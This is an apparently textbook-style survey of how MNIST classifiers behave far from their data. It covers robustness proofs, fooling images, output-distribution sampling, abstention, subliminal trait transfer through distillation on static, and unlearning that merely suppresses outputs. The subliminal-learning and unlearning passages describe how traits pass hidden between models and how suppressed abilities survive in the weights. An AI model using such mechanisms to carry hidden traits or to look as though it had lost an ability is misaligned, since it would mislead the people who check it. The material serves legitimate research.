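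Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. Networks score much higher if their training includes the limits on each unit, because training then favours weights that keep those limits tight. In *Certified Training* (2022), Müller, Eckert and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 93% for pixel changes of up to 0.3. No attack within that range can lower this figure, which is higher than the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured under attack.

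### What a proof covers

A proof for changes of up to 0.1 covers every image in which each pixel has moved by at most 25 grey levels. Each pixel then has at least 26 possible values, even if it starts blank, so the region around a single digit contains more than $10^{1109}$ images. But the regions around all 10,000 test images together make up less than 1 part in $10^{545}$ of the input space.

Such a proof can still distinguish functions that a test score can't, such as a good network and the copy of it that answers 3 whenever all four corner pixels contain ink. The copy fails verification because adding faint ink to the corners is a permitted change and makes it answer 3. If the copy answered 3 only when those pixels were more than half inked, a proof covering changes of up to 0.1 would not detect the difference.

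Ordinary variation in handwriting can also take a digit outside the region. Moving the stem in the earlier example by one pixel changes one pixel value by 0.76, so even a proof for changes of up to 0.3 doesn't cover the shifted digit, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

The proof also applies only to the images checked. Certified accuracy on new digits is estimated from a sample, like test accuracy, and at 93% the margin of error is about 0.5 percentage points.

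A network's answer can be wrong even when it is proven to stay the same under small changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues found changes within the certified region of provably robust networks that made human judges see a different digit. Because the proofs were correct, the networks had to keep their original answer, which was wrong for the changed image.

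## Testing on images that are not digits

Images such as static, a blank frame or a shrunken photograph of a shoe lie far outside the regions that a robustness proof covers. No digit is the right answer for these images, so tests on them measure the network's confidence instead of its accuracy.

### Why confidence can be high far from the data

The ten softmax probabilities always add up to 1, with no share for "none of these", so the highest is at least 10%, even for an image of static. It equals 10% only when all ten logits are equal. Ordinary training doesn't push the logits toward equality on static, because the loss depends only on the training digits, and for those it falls as the correct logit increases relative to the others.

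Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the problem is built into ReLU networks. Take any image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor $\alpha$. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and the pattern of on and off can change only a finite number of times. After the last change, every logit follows a straight line:

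$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha v_k + a_k$$

The digit with the largest $v_k$ then pulls ahead without limit, and its probability approaches 1. For example, if its lead over each of the other nine digits is $0.2\alpha$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-0.2\alpha}}$$

The network's confidence is 12% for $\alpha = 1$, 45% for $\alpha = 10$ and 99.96% for $\alpha = 50$. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the rise.

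The theorem doesn't strictly apply to MNIST, because pixel values stop at 255 and multiplying them by 50 would take most of them far beyond that. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much multiplication it takes in practice to make a network confident. They trained a LeNet on MNIST, gave it images of random static, and multiplied the pixel values until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5. They then capped the pixel values at 255 to make the images valid again, and the confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of them.

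Other kinds of noise had less effect. On blurred noise, the same network's confidence averaged 46%, compared with 99% on test digits. But when the researchers adjusted each blurred noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, the average rose to 100%. The altered images still looked nothing like digits.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, dispute the usual view that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar images. Across eight datasets, they found that outputs often drift toward a constant as the images become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best answer possible without seeing the image. For MNIST, that answer would give each digit a probability equal to its share of the training set, between 9% and 11%, which is about the lowest confidence a network can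 have.

The LeNet's results partly fit this pattern. Its average confidence fell from 99% on digits to 65% on pictures of clothing, 49% on grey photographs and 46% on blurred noise. Nobody chose these images to mislead the network, so the averages don't conflict with the theorem or the search for high confidence, which show that confidently misclassified images exist and are easy to find.

Some classifiers become uncertain on images far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink toward zero as the image gets further from the training images. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so each digit gets a probability of about 10%. Hein and colleagues say that guaranteeing the same for ordinary neural networks is an open problem.

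### Images evolved to fool a network

The best-known examples of a network confidently classifying meaningless images come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They took a LeNet with a test error of 0.94% and searched for images that it would classify with high confidence. Their program started from random noise and kept the best image found so far for each digit. At each step it picked one of these images at random, changed some of its pixels, and ran the result through the network. If the network gave the new image a higher probability for any digit than it gave that digit's current best image, the new image replaced it.

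In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images for all ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence, but the images still looked like static. The researchers had hoped they would become recognisable, so they tried a second method that draws regular patterns. A small program computes each pixel's grey from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had used the same method to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked. When images were selected by the network's confidence instead, the patterns again reached 99.99% without looking like digits, though they shared some features with digits. Images classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

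Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier only has to separate the digits from each other. It divides the whole input space into ten regions, and the region for a 2 can be far larger than the part of it that contains handwritten 2s. A bar at the bottom helps distinguish a 2 from the other digits, so an image with a strong enough bar can lie deep inside that region even if the rest of the 2 is missing.

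They also tested whether separately trained networks share these faults. They trained two MNIST networks with the same design but different random starting weights, evolved 300 patterned images for each, and gave each set to the other network. On average, the other network assigned the same digit to 46% of the images. For 27%, both networks assigned the same digit with at least 99% confidence. Random agreement would be about 10%, so the two functions have much in common far from the data. But they disagree on more than half of these images, while two networks with error rates near 1% must agree on at least about 98% of the test digits.

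### The output distribution

Fooling images prove that a network can be confidently wrong, but not how common such images are. To answer that, we need the output distribution, which counts how many images in the input space receive each output value. It is simplest for a network that only separates 0s from 1s and has a single logit $z$, where a positive value means 1 and a negative value means 0. The probability of a 1 is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the output distribution is

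$$\rho(z) = \text{number of images } x \text{ with } f(x) = z$$

In practice, the logits go into bins of width 1, and the result is a histogram.

Drawing random images isn't enough to estimate this histogram, because almost all of them would be static and fall in the same few bins. If the images in some bin make up 1 in $10^{800}$ of the input space, random sampling will never find one.

The Wang–Landau algorithm avoids this difficulty. Physicists use it to count how many arrangements of a system have a given energy. Pakman and colleagues used it to explore a network's possible weights, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the weights fixed and explored the possible images.

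The algorithm stores two numbers for each bin. The first, $S$, is an estimate of the logarithm of the number of images in the bin, and the second counts visits. Both start at zero. The search begins with a test digit and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a new image $x'$ by changing a pixel of the current image $x$.
2. Move to the new image or stay, with a probability that depends on the two bins' values of $S$.
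3. Add a fixed amount to $S$ for the bin where the search now is, and add one to its visits.
4. Once the bins have had roughly equal numbers of visits, halve the fixed amount, reset the visits to zero and continue with the current values of $S$.

The probability of accepting a move in step 2 is

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{S(z)-S(z')}\,\frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Ignore the fraction for now. If $S$ is 12 for the current bin and 10 for the new one, the search always moves. In the opposite direction, it moves with a probability of $e^{-2}$, or 14%. The rule therefore favours bins with a low $S$, which at first are simply the ones the search has rarely visited.

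If one bin contains 1,000 images and another contains 10, a search that accepted every move would spend 100 times as long in the first. Each visit to a bin raises its $S$, which makes the search less likely to return. The visits even out when the two values of $S$ differ by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, because the acceptance rule then cancels the difference in size. The difference in $S$ between two bins therefore estimates the natural logarithm of the ratio of their image counts.

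This works badly on images if the proposed changes are random, since changing a random pixel in static nearly always gives more static. Liu and colleagues instead use the network's gradient to choose the pixel. Backpropagation gives the effect of each pixel on the logit, and the slope of $S$ shows which way the logit must move to reach a less crowded bin. (Because $S$ changes in steps from bin to bin, they interpolate to get a slope.) The chain rule combines the two:

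$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{dS}{dz}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The sampler is more likely to propose pixel changes that would increase this quantity by a large amount. The fraction in the acceptance rule corrects for this preference, which would otherwise distort the counts. For example, if the sampler has a 2% chance of proposing a move and a 0.5% chance of proposing the reverse, the fraction is one quarter.

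Using the gradient made the search much faster. With random pixel changes, the search took 60 million steps over about 10 days and covered only logits from −55 to −53. The gradient-based version covered logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds of step 4.

### Checking the sampler on tiny images

Liu and colleagues first tested their sampler on a case where they could check its results. They shrank MNIST's 0s and 1s to 5 by 5 pixels, made each pixel black or white, and trained a small CNN that reached 99.7% test accuracy. They then ran all 33,554,432 possible images through the network and counted the outputs. The sampler's histogram matched the full count almost exactly.

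The histogram of logits had one wide peak near −5, where the network gives a 0 a probability of 99.3%. The researchers had expected most images to get logits near zero, where the network is unsure, with smaller peaks on either side for the real digits.

### What a zero-or-one network does with the input space

A CNN trained on images of the usual size correctly classified 97.8% of the 0s and 1s in the test set. By the sampler's estimate, most of the input space has a logit near −55, which means the network classifies these images as 0s, with only about a 1 in $10^{24}$ probability of a 1. The test digits had logits between −20 and 12, so the network is more confident that typical static is a 0 than it is about any real 0 in the test set.

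Images with logits in the range of real digits are much rarer. The researchers estimate that images with logits near −20 are rarer than those near −55 by a factor of $e^{2000}$, and that images near 18 are rarer than those near −55 by a factor of $e^{5500}$. The second figure can't be right, because the whole input space contains only about $e^{4347}$ images, so even a bin with a single image couldn't be rarer than another bin by more than that. The estimates had probably not converged. The number of images may well fall steadily from negative to positive logits, as the researchers report, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

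To see what the images looked like, they drew 200 from each group of logits, making 50,000 pixel changes between draws so that the images would be nearly unrelated. They found no recognisable digit in the groups they inspected at the two ends of the sampled range. If the 200 draws in a group were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of its images look like digits. The true share is probably far smaller, but 200 images are too few to estimate it. Readable digits exist at these logits, since the test digits have some of the same values, but images of static greatly outnumber them.

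As the logit rose, more of the sampled images had blank backgrounds. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network relies heavily on the background, and that it treats static as a 0 because static is slightly closer to the 0s than to the 1s. They say that both ideas need more rigorous experiments. The CNN's design may also contribute, because averaging the feature maps before the last layer probably discards much of the information about where the strokes are. LeNet-5 keeps more of this information, so its output distribution could be quite different.

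The sampler combines the Wang–Landau algorithm with gradient-based proposals. Each has a convergence guarantee separately, but the researchers have no proof that the estimates converge when the two are combined. The sampler is also slow on larger networks. They tried it on a ResNet-18 that got every test digit right and found inputs with logits down to about −220, again without recognisable digits. The estimates were still changing when they stopped the search, so they draw no conclusions about the ResNet's output distribution.

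### Precision and recall over the input space

In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues turn the output distribution into a score, partly because the ranking of networks depends on which negative examples are chosen. For example, the MLP and the CNN switched order when the negative examples were Japanese characters. The table shows how well each network's logits separate MNIST's 1s from the Japanese characters and from three other sets, with 100 meaning perfect separation.

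| Network | 0s | Clothing | Japanese characters | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.81 | 98.87 | 93.93 | 79.42 |
| MLP | 100.00 | 99.42 | 92.03 | 90.68 |
| ResNet trained with noise | 100.00 | 99.11 | 93.93 | 95.10 |
| Generative ResNet | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.87 |

The generative ResNet learned to produce 1s from training data that contained no 0s. It ranks third on the 0s and first on everything else. The MLP ties for first on the 0s and ranks second on clothing, third on EMNIST and last on Japanese characters.

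All four networks scored only between 14 and 16 when the 50,000 or more recovered MNIST digits were used as negative examples. The low scores probably come from the test rather than the networks. About one in nine of those digits is itself a 1, and a perfect detector of 1s would score about 15 if the test counted those 1s as negatives.

*OMNIINPUT* avoids choosing negative examples by letting the sampler find the test images. People look at images from each bin and score how much each resembles a 1, from 0 to 1. Let $r(z)$ be the average score in a bin. If the network calls every image with a logit of at least $\lambda$ a 1, its precision is the share of those images that people also see as a 1:

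$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} r(z)\,\rho(z)}{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} \rho(z)}$$

Recall is the share of all images of a 1 that the network classifies as a 1. It has the same numerator as precision, but its denominator is the number of images in the whole input space that people would see as a 1. Nobody knows this number, but it is the same for every network, so we can compare networks' recall using only the numerators.

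Some invented numbers show how extreme the weighting is.

| Logit | Number of images | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{900}$ | 0 |
| 11 | $10^{850}$ | 0.5 |
| 12 | $10^{800}$ | 1 |

The precision is 100% with a threshold of 12, 50% at 11, and 1 in $2 \times 10^{50}$ at 10. The most crowded bin above the threshold practically determines the precision, so an error in the sampler's counts can change it completely.

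The noise-trained ResNet did best overall and the MLP came second. Each made one mistake on the 2,115 test images of a 0 or 1, for a test accuracy of 99.95%. The generative ResNet had fairly good precision but low recall. The CNN's precision was close to zero at every threshold. It also had by far the lowest test accuracy of these classifiers, at 97.87%, or 45 mistakes, so there was already some sign of a problem in the ordinary test results.

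The images with the highest logits also differed between networks. The CNN's had blank backgrounds. The MLP's looked like a 0 with ink and background swapped, which puts ink in the middle of the frame, where a 1 has its stem. That may be why people gave the MLP's images an average score of 0.73 at a logit of 17. The noise-trained ResNet's images looked like 1s covered in noise. The generative ResNet's were cleaner, but their noise varied less.

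Liu and colleagues conclude that training with noise generally helps, but their evidence is limited. They left out the ordinary ResNet because of the sampling problems, so the best network can't be compared with a version trained without noise. The second-best network was an MLP trained without noise. Adding noise to the CNN's training images raised its test accuracy to 99.33%, but its precision over the input space stayed near zero. They also say their findings are specific to the networks they trained.

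The method still needs human judges. Between 40 and 50 images per bin were enough for a stable result, but with at least 200 bins, one network can require 8,000 or more judgements. A standard automatic measure of image quality couldn't replace the judges. For the MLP, it gave better scores to images that people scored at about 0.2 than to those they scored at 0.73.

### Should every image count equally?

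These results depend on giving every image in the input space the same weight. The argument for this is that it leaves no image out, whereas a test collection contains only what somebody thought to include. Few people would have thought to test an MLP on 0s with ink and background swapped. A classifier may also receive images its designers never expected, such as the output of a broken scanner or patterns chosen by an attacker. If we know nothing about which images will arrive, any unequal weighting would be a guess.

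But we usually know roughly what images a network will receive. Almost every image in the input space is static, and nobody will submit static to a machine that reads ZIP codes. If one in 10,000 images is not a digit, and the network confidently labels all of these as digits, the mistakes add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. A network with a precision near zero over the input space could still read ZIP codes well.

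Equal weighting also depends on the file format. If we stored the same digits with only black and white pixels, there would be $2^{784}$ possible images, and images with grey pixels would no longer be counted. The handwriting and the task would hardly change, but the precision might be very different.

The objection seems right if the aim is to predict how often a network will make mistakes in use. It matters less if the aim is to tell whether two networks compute the same function. If their output distributions differ, the functions must differ, no matter which images anyone submits. Different functions can still have the same distribution, because it counts images without recording which ones they are. The sampled images are useful for either aim, since we can learn something about the MLP from a reversed 0 even if we ignore the counts.

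A later version of *OMNIINPUT* refers to internet-scale data in its title, and Liu and colleagues now describe the input space in those terms. This brings the method closer to images that people might submit, but someone must decide which data to include.

### Letting the network abstain

The simplest remedy is for the system to give no answer when its highest probability is below a threshold, such as 90%, and pass the image to a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this as adding an extra label for rejection. A higher threshold lowers the error rate on accepted images but rejects more images, so the user has to decide how many rejections to tolerate for each mistake avoided.

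The paper distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for images that could belong to either of two classes, from novelty rejection, for images unlike the training data. A confidence threshold is suited to rejecting ambiguous images, because a network's confidence will fall below the threshold when it gives 50% to 4 and 45% to 9. It is suited to rejecting novel images only if confidence also falls on them, and Hein and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to rely on that.

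Their experiments include a remedy that uses noise for half the images in each training step and adds a loss term penalising the highest log-probability on them. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every digit a probability of 10%. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the one the network classifies with the highest confidence and trains on that, much as adversarial training does with digits.

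The table compares one network of each kind, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the test digits. Each figure is the share of non-digit images that the threshold also accepts.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise | Noise with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 37.4% | 35.8% | 31.3% |
| Clothing | 12.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Grey photographs | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Blurred noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
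| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Test error on digits | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |

Noise training nearly closes the gap for altered noise and also helps with clothing, which the networks never saw in training. It does little for EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters. Some letters, such as O and l, look like digits, so a perfect result on EMNIST may be impossible. The threshold also rejects 500 of the 10,000 test digits, far more than the 51 that the ordinary network misclassifies.

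Another approach is to add an eleventh class for images that are not digits. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the MNIST training set as this class and retrained the network. They then evolved images against the new network, added 1,000 of them to the class, retrained, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. By then the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%. On ImageNet, one round of the same retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from MNIST digits.

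This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of noise training, because the two tests differ. Hein and colleagues searched only within 0.3 of a noise image, while evolution could change the pixels by any amount. The 0.2% and 4.2% in the table therefore don't measure how these networks would do against an unrestricted search.

We can also measure an image's familiarity separately from the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to reject improbable ones. But Hein and colleagues cite later work in which such models gave high probabilities to images unlike their training data. The generative ResNet's results are more encouraging, but it had to recognise only one digit.

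*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses distance instead. If a network classifies an image as a 4, the method measures the distance from the image's internal representation to that of the nearest training 4, and abstains if the distance is extreme for that digit. This avoids a problem with softmax confidence, which can rise as an image moves away from the training digits. The protection depends on the representation, though. Jacobsen and colleagues could change what an image shows without changing a network's hidden units, and a distance computed from those units would not detect the change.

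Images of static or clothing are easy cases for any of these methods because they differ from digits in overall brightness and texture. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) uses harder cases. It trains a classifier only on the digits 0 to 5, with some labels deliberately wrong, and measures how often the classifier abstains on 6 to 9. Those four digits come from the same writers, forms and scanning as the rest, so a classifier can reject them only by their shape.

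## How networks with matching outputs can still differ

A network can learn to read digits by copying another network's outputs on images of static, even though those outputs look meaningless. The experiment that showed this used distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. People mostly use distillation to replace a large network with one that takes less compute to run.

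In ordinary distillation, the student receives the teacher's probabilities for each image instead of a label. If $p^T_k$ and $p^S_k$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for digit $k$, the usual loss is the KL divergence between them:

$$L = \sum_k p^T_k \ln \frac{p^T_k}{p^S_k}$$

The loss is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities are equal. Its gradient for each of the student's logits is $p^S_k - p^T_k$, so training works as it does with labels, except that the teacher's probabilities are the targets. If the teacher assigns a carelessly written 4 a 70% probability of being a 4 and 30% of being a 9, the student also learns that the image resembles a 9, which the label doesn't show.

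### A student that never sees a digit

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave an MNIST network three extra outputs with no purpose. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their procedure was:

1. Build an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra. Make two copies with the same random starting weights, a teacher and a student.
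2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labelled digits for five epochs, using only the ten digit logits in the loss.
3. Generate 60,000 images of random static.
4. Train the student for five epochs to match the teacher's three extra outputs on the static.
5. Use the student's ten digit logits to classify the MNIST test images.

The student never receives a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit logits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student in the original experiment still classified over 50% of the test digits correctly. Kitkana and Arora's student networks averaged 55.3%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

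The teacher's training loss doesn't depend on the extra outputs, but they still change because they are weighted sums of the hidden units, which change as the teacher learns the digits. The student's loss doesn't depend on its ten digit outputs, so the weights leading to them keep their random initial values. The student still classifies more than half of the digits correctly, so whatever it has learned about digits must be in its hidden layers.

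In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the control with different starting weights. They used a smaller MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 extra outputs. Their teacher reached 96.4% accuracy.

| Student | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, no training | 8.37% |
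| Same starting weights, only the extra outputs' weights trained | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

With different starting weights, the student does no better than guessing, although its teacher is just as good. The fourth row had to equal the third, because the extra outputs' weights have no effect on the digit logits. The last row shows that changing the hidden layer alone gives nearly the full effect.

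### Why the starting weights matter

For example, a single hidden unit might multiply one pixel $x$ by a weight $w$, and an extra output might multiply the result by $-0.8$. The teacher starts with $w = 1.0$, and learning the digits raises $w$ to 1.2. On an image of static where $x$ is 0.5, this changes the teacher's extra output from −0.40 to −0.48.

A student with the same starting weights outputs −0.40 and must reach −0.48. Because its second weight is negative, it must raise $w$, as the teacher did. If only $w$ can change, the student matches the teacher exactly once $w$ reaches 1.2. Another student, whose second weight starts at $+0.8$ instead of $-0.8$, outputs 0.40. This is too high, so its first step lowers $w$, moving it away from the teacher's value.

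The same reasoning works for a whole network. Cloud and colleagues proved a result for a single training step, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write in a simple form. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the change that learning the digits made to the teacher's weights. Let $e(\theta)$ be the list of extra outputs on all the static images. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's extra outputs have changed by about

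$$e(\theta_0 + \Delta) - e(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta$$

where $J$ is a table of how fast each extra output changes with each weight. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to close this gap. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, backpropagation gives its first step as

$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply each weight's change in the student by its change in the teacher and add up the products:

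$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. If the teacher itself took just one small step down the gradient $g$ of the digit loss, then $\Delta = -\eta_T\, g$, and the student's step changes its own digit loss by about

$$g \cdot \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \le 0$$

A training step that moves the student toward the teacher's extra outputs therefore also improves the student's digit outputs, unless the teacher's training didn't affect those extra outputs. If the two networks started from different random weights, most of the gap between their extra outputs comes from that difference, and closing that gap has no particular connection to recognizing digits.

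### From one step to three hundred

This argument applies only to a student's first step, and only if the teacher stays close to the starting weights. Zhang and Chen tested the second condition by raising the teacher's learning rate. The student's accuracy rose at first, because a better teacher changes its extra outputs more clearly. It then fell once the teacher's weights had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

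Kitkana and Arora examined the later steps. At each step they compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs, which the student trained on, with the gradient for classifying digits, which they only measured. The two pointed in partly the same direction on 78% of steps. The agreement was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Their network has about 270,000 parameters, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in size, as often negative as positive. The student takes about 300 steps, so a slight but consistent agreement can add up.

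To check that this small overlap causes the learning, they removed it. Whenever the gradient for the extra outputs, $g_e$, had a positive overlap with the digit gradient $g$, they replaced it with

$$g_e - \frac{g_e \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\, g$$

which has no overlap. The students' average accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while their loss on the extra outputs followed practically the same curve as before. So two students can start from the same weights and match the teacher's extra outputs about equally well, yet one reads more than half of the digits and the other reads none better than chance.

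However, Kitkana and Arora left the gradient unchanged on steps where it worked against digit classification, so some of the drop may come from harmful steps that helpful steps no longer offset. The experiment still shows that the students need the overlap to learn the digits.

Li and colleagues explain the accumulation by splitting each training step into a part that always favours the teacher's digit outputs and other parts that vary from step to step. Their derivation assumes that the varying parts are noise that averages out over training. This is plausible and fits their measurements, but they don't prove it.

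### Which outputs and which images carry the information

The number of extra outputs limits how much the student can learn. Li and colleagues tried between 1 and 100. Accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off at around 5 to 10 outputs, and even the best students reached only about 83%. Each extra output is one weighted sum of the hidden units, so a few of them reveal only a few combinations of the changes in the hidden layer. (With the KL loss, a single extra output teaches nothing at all, because softmax gives it a probability of 1 whatever its logit is.)

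Li and colleagues found that the student did best when it copied the extra outputs on static, whether the pixels were drawn from a uniform distribution or a bell curve. It did worse when it copied them on MNIST images, and it did even worse or failed with a constant grey image or digits with shuffled pixels. Their explanation is that static varies in every direction and so tests all the weights, while digits vary in far fewer ways, so many changes in the weights don't show up in the outputs.

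Blank and colleagues froze all the weights and trained only the student's biases, the constants that each unit adds to its sum. Accuracy stayed near 10%. A bias shifts a unit's sum by the same amount for every image, whereas the teacher learned to respond to particular patterns of pixels, which probably requires changing the weights.

A student network that copies a teacher's digit logits on digit images, as in ordinary distillation, can pick up much less of the teacher's other behaviour. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, with separate outputs for each. They then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while continuing its normal digit training. The student started from the network before this change and copied only the teacher's digit logits on MNIST images.

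Convolutional students acquired practically none of the confusion. An MLP with only four hidden units acquired it at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider MLPs acquired less. The student could match the teacher on digits without making its mistakes on clothing, because most of the weight changes behind those mistakes hardly affected the digit logits. (Simulated quantum networks, the main subject of the paper, acquired nearly all of the confusion.)

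### Relearning digits a network seems not to know

Two networks with matching outputs on digits can also respond differently to further training. Cloud's essay *Omniscaling to MNIST* describes an experiment by two of his colleagues on unlearning, which means training a network to behave as if it had never learned something.

Researchers trained a filtered network only on 0s and 1s. They then took a base network that could read the other digits and trained it to copy the filtered network's outputs on all ten digits, until the outputs were almost equal. If the filtered network takes a 7 for a 1, the resulting suppressed network does too. Someone who tested both on the MNIST digits would conclude that neither can read anything but 0 and 1.

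The experimenters then trained both networks on the digits 2 to 9. The suppressed network learned them much more easily than the filtered network, and more easily than a network with random weights. Its weights therefore still contained useful information about digits that its outputs no longer showed.

For example, suppose a network's hidden unit computes $wx$ and its output is $v$ times that value. One network has $w = 2$ and another has $w = 0.1$, but both have $v = 0$, so both output zero for every $x$. We then train each for one step to output 1 when $x$ is 1, using squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Only $v$ changes, by an amount proportional to $w$.

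| | Before training | $v$ after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with $w = 2$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Network with $w = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The first network's output rises 400 times as much, even though the two learned functions were identical. Training depends on how the outputs change with the weights, which the outputs alone don't determine. In the MNIST experiment, the suppressed network may have kept hidden units that respond to the top of a 7 or the loop of a 9, and needed only to reconnect them to its outputs. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by one of the researchers on the project, gives this explanation for the fast relearning but says there is no formal proof.

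Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found the same pattern in language models, with an additional control. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text and another only on English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched it closely. When the researchers then trained both students and the English-only model on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

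Both students went through the same matching process, so that process can't have caused the fast relearning. The likely cause is the old weights. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues shrank the weights in a copy of a suppressed model and mixed in random noise, then trained the copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. The more they altered the weights, the more slowly the copy relearned the suppressed ability and the more computation it needed to recover its other abilities.

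The MNIST experimenters concluded that probably no pattern of outputs on the digits could guarantee that a network has really lost its knowledge. The experiment supports this for the method they used, though they acknowledge that another way of training the suppressed network might work better. They also matched the suppressed and filtered networks only on digits. Testing the two on static might have exposed differences between them, given what static revealed about the teacher. In the small example with $w$ and $v$, however, no input could have done so.

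### Do results on MNIST carry over to large models?

Cloud uses these experiments to argue that researchers should test ideas about AI on MNIST first. His rule of thumb is that good ideas work at every scale, so a method meant for powerful future systems should also work on a small digit classifier. He points out that MNIST experiments helped to establish convolutional networks, dropout and the existence of adversarial examples. Such experiments are quick, so researchers can try many ideas, and they help expose ideas that work only because of an accidental property of current language models.

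In the suppression experiment, training language models from scratch was slow, so two members of the team tried the idea on MNIST and got results quickly, which gave the others the confidence to continue. Cloud and colleagues first saw subliminal learning in language models, where a student acquired a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers the teacher had written. They then turned to MNIST to check that the effect wasn't peculiar to language models.

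Cloud also says his rule is false if taken literally. Language models work well because they exploit the structure of language, which MNIST lacks, and some abilities appear only in large systems. He thinks success on MNIST is not enough without a plausible argument that the method will work on real systems. He adds that many classic MNIST results now look irrelevant to understanding language models, perhaps because researchers spent too long on one problem. The rule is also less useful if future systems resemble today's language models, since researchers can then study today's models directly.

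A commenter on the essay considers MNIST too easy to require interesting computation. The commenter argues that many good ideas work only above some minimum scale, so researchers who insist on MNIST will discard them, and that other ideas work only on MNIST and similarly easy datasets. The commenter recommends slightly harder image sets such as Fashion-MNIST, on which networks still train in seconds.

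The evidence on subliminal learning partly supports both sides. Li and colleagues told a language model with 7 billion parameters that it loved cats, then had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists named the cat as its favourite animal 91% of the time, up from 3% before training. The choice of data mattered, as it did on MNIST. When the student was trained on answers to medical questions instead of numbers, it named the cat only 34% of the time.

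Shared starting weights matter in language models too. In Blank and colleagues' version, a student that started from the teacher's own model chose cats 68% of the time, up from 2%. Four students from the same family but of different sizes either hardly changed or chose cats less often. Language models can also pick up an ability, as the networks did in the MNIST experiment. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on a teacher's probabilities for unrelated text partly learned an arbitrary function computed by a small random network. All three students predicted the function's values on new inputs better than always guessing the average.

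But the explanation may not carry over to MNIST. Blank and colleagues attribute most of the effect in language models to one fixed list of numbers that the student learns to add to its internal activations. Training only the constants in the MNIST network would allow a similar shift, but it didn't produce the effect. The MNIST effect also appears when all the weights are trained with plain gradient descent, whereas Blank and colleagues saw the effect in their language models only when they trained a small set of added weights and used an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. They mention other researchers who got it with plain gradient descent, but they couldn't reproduce that result.

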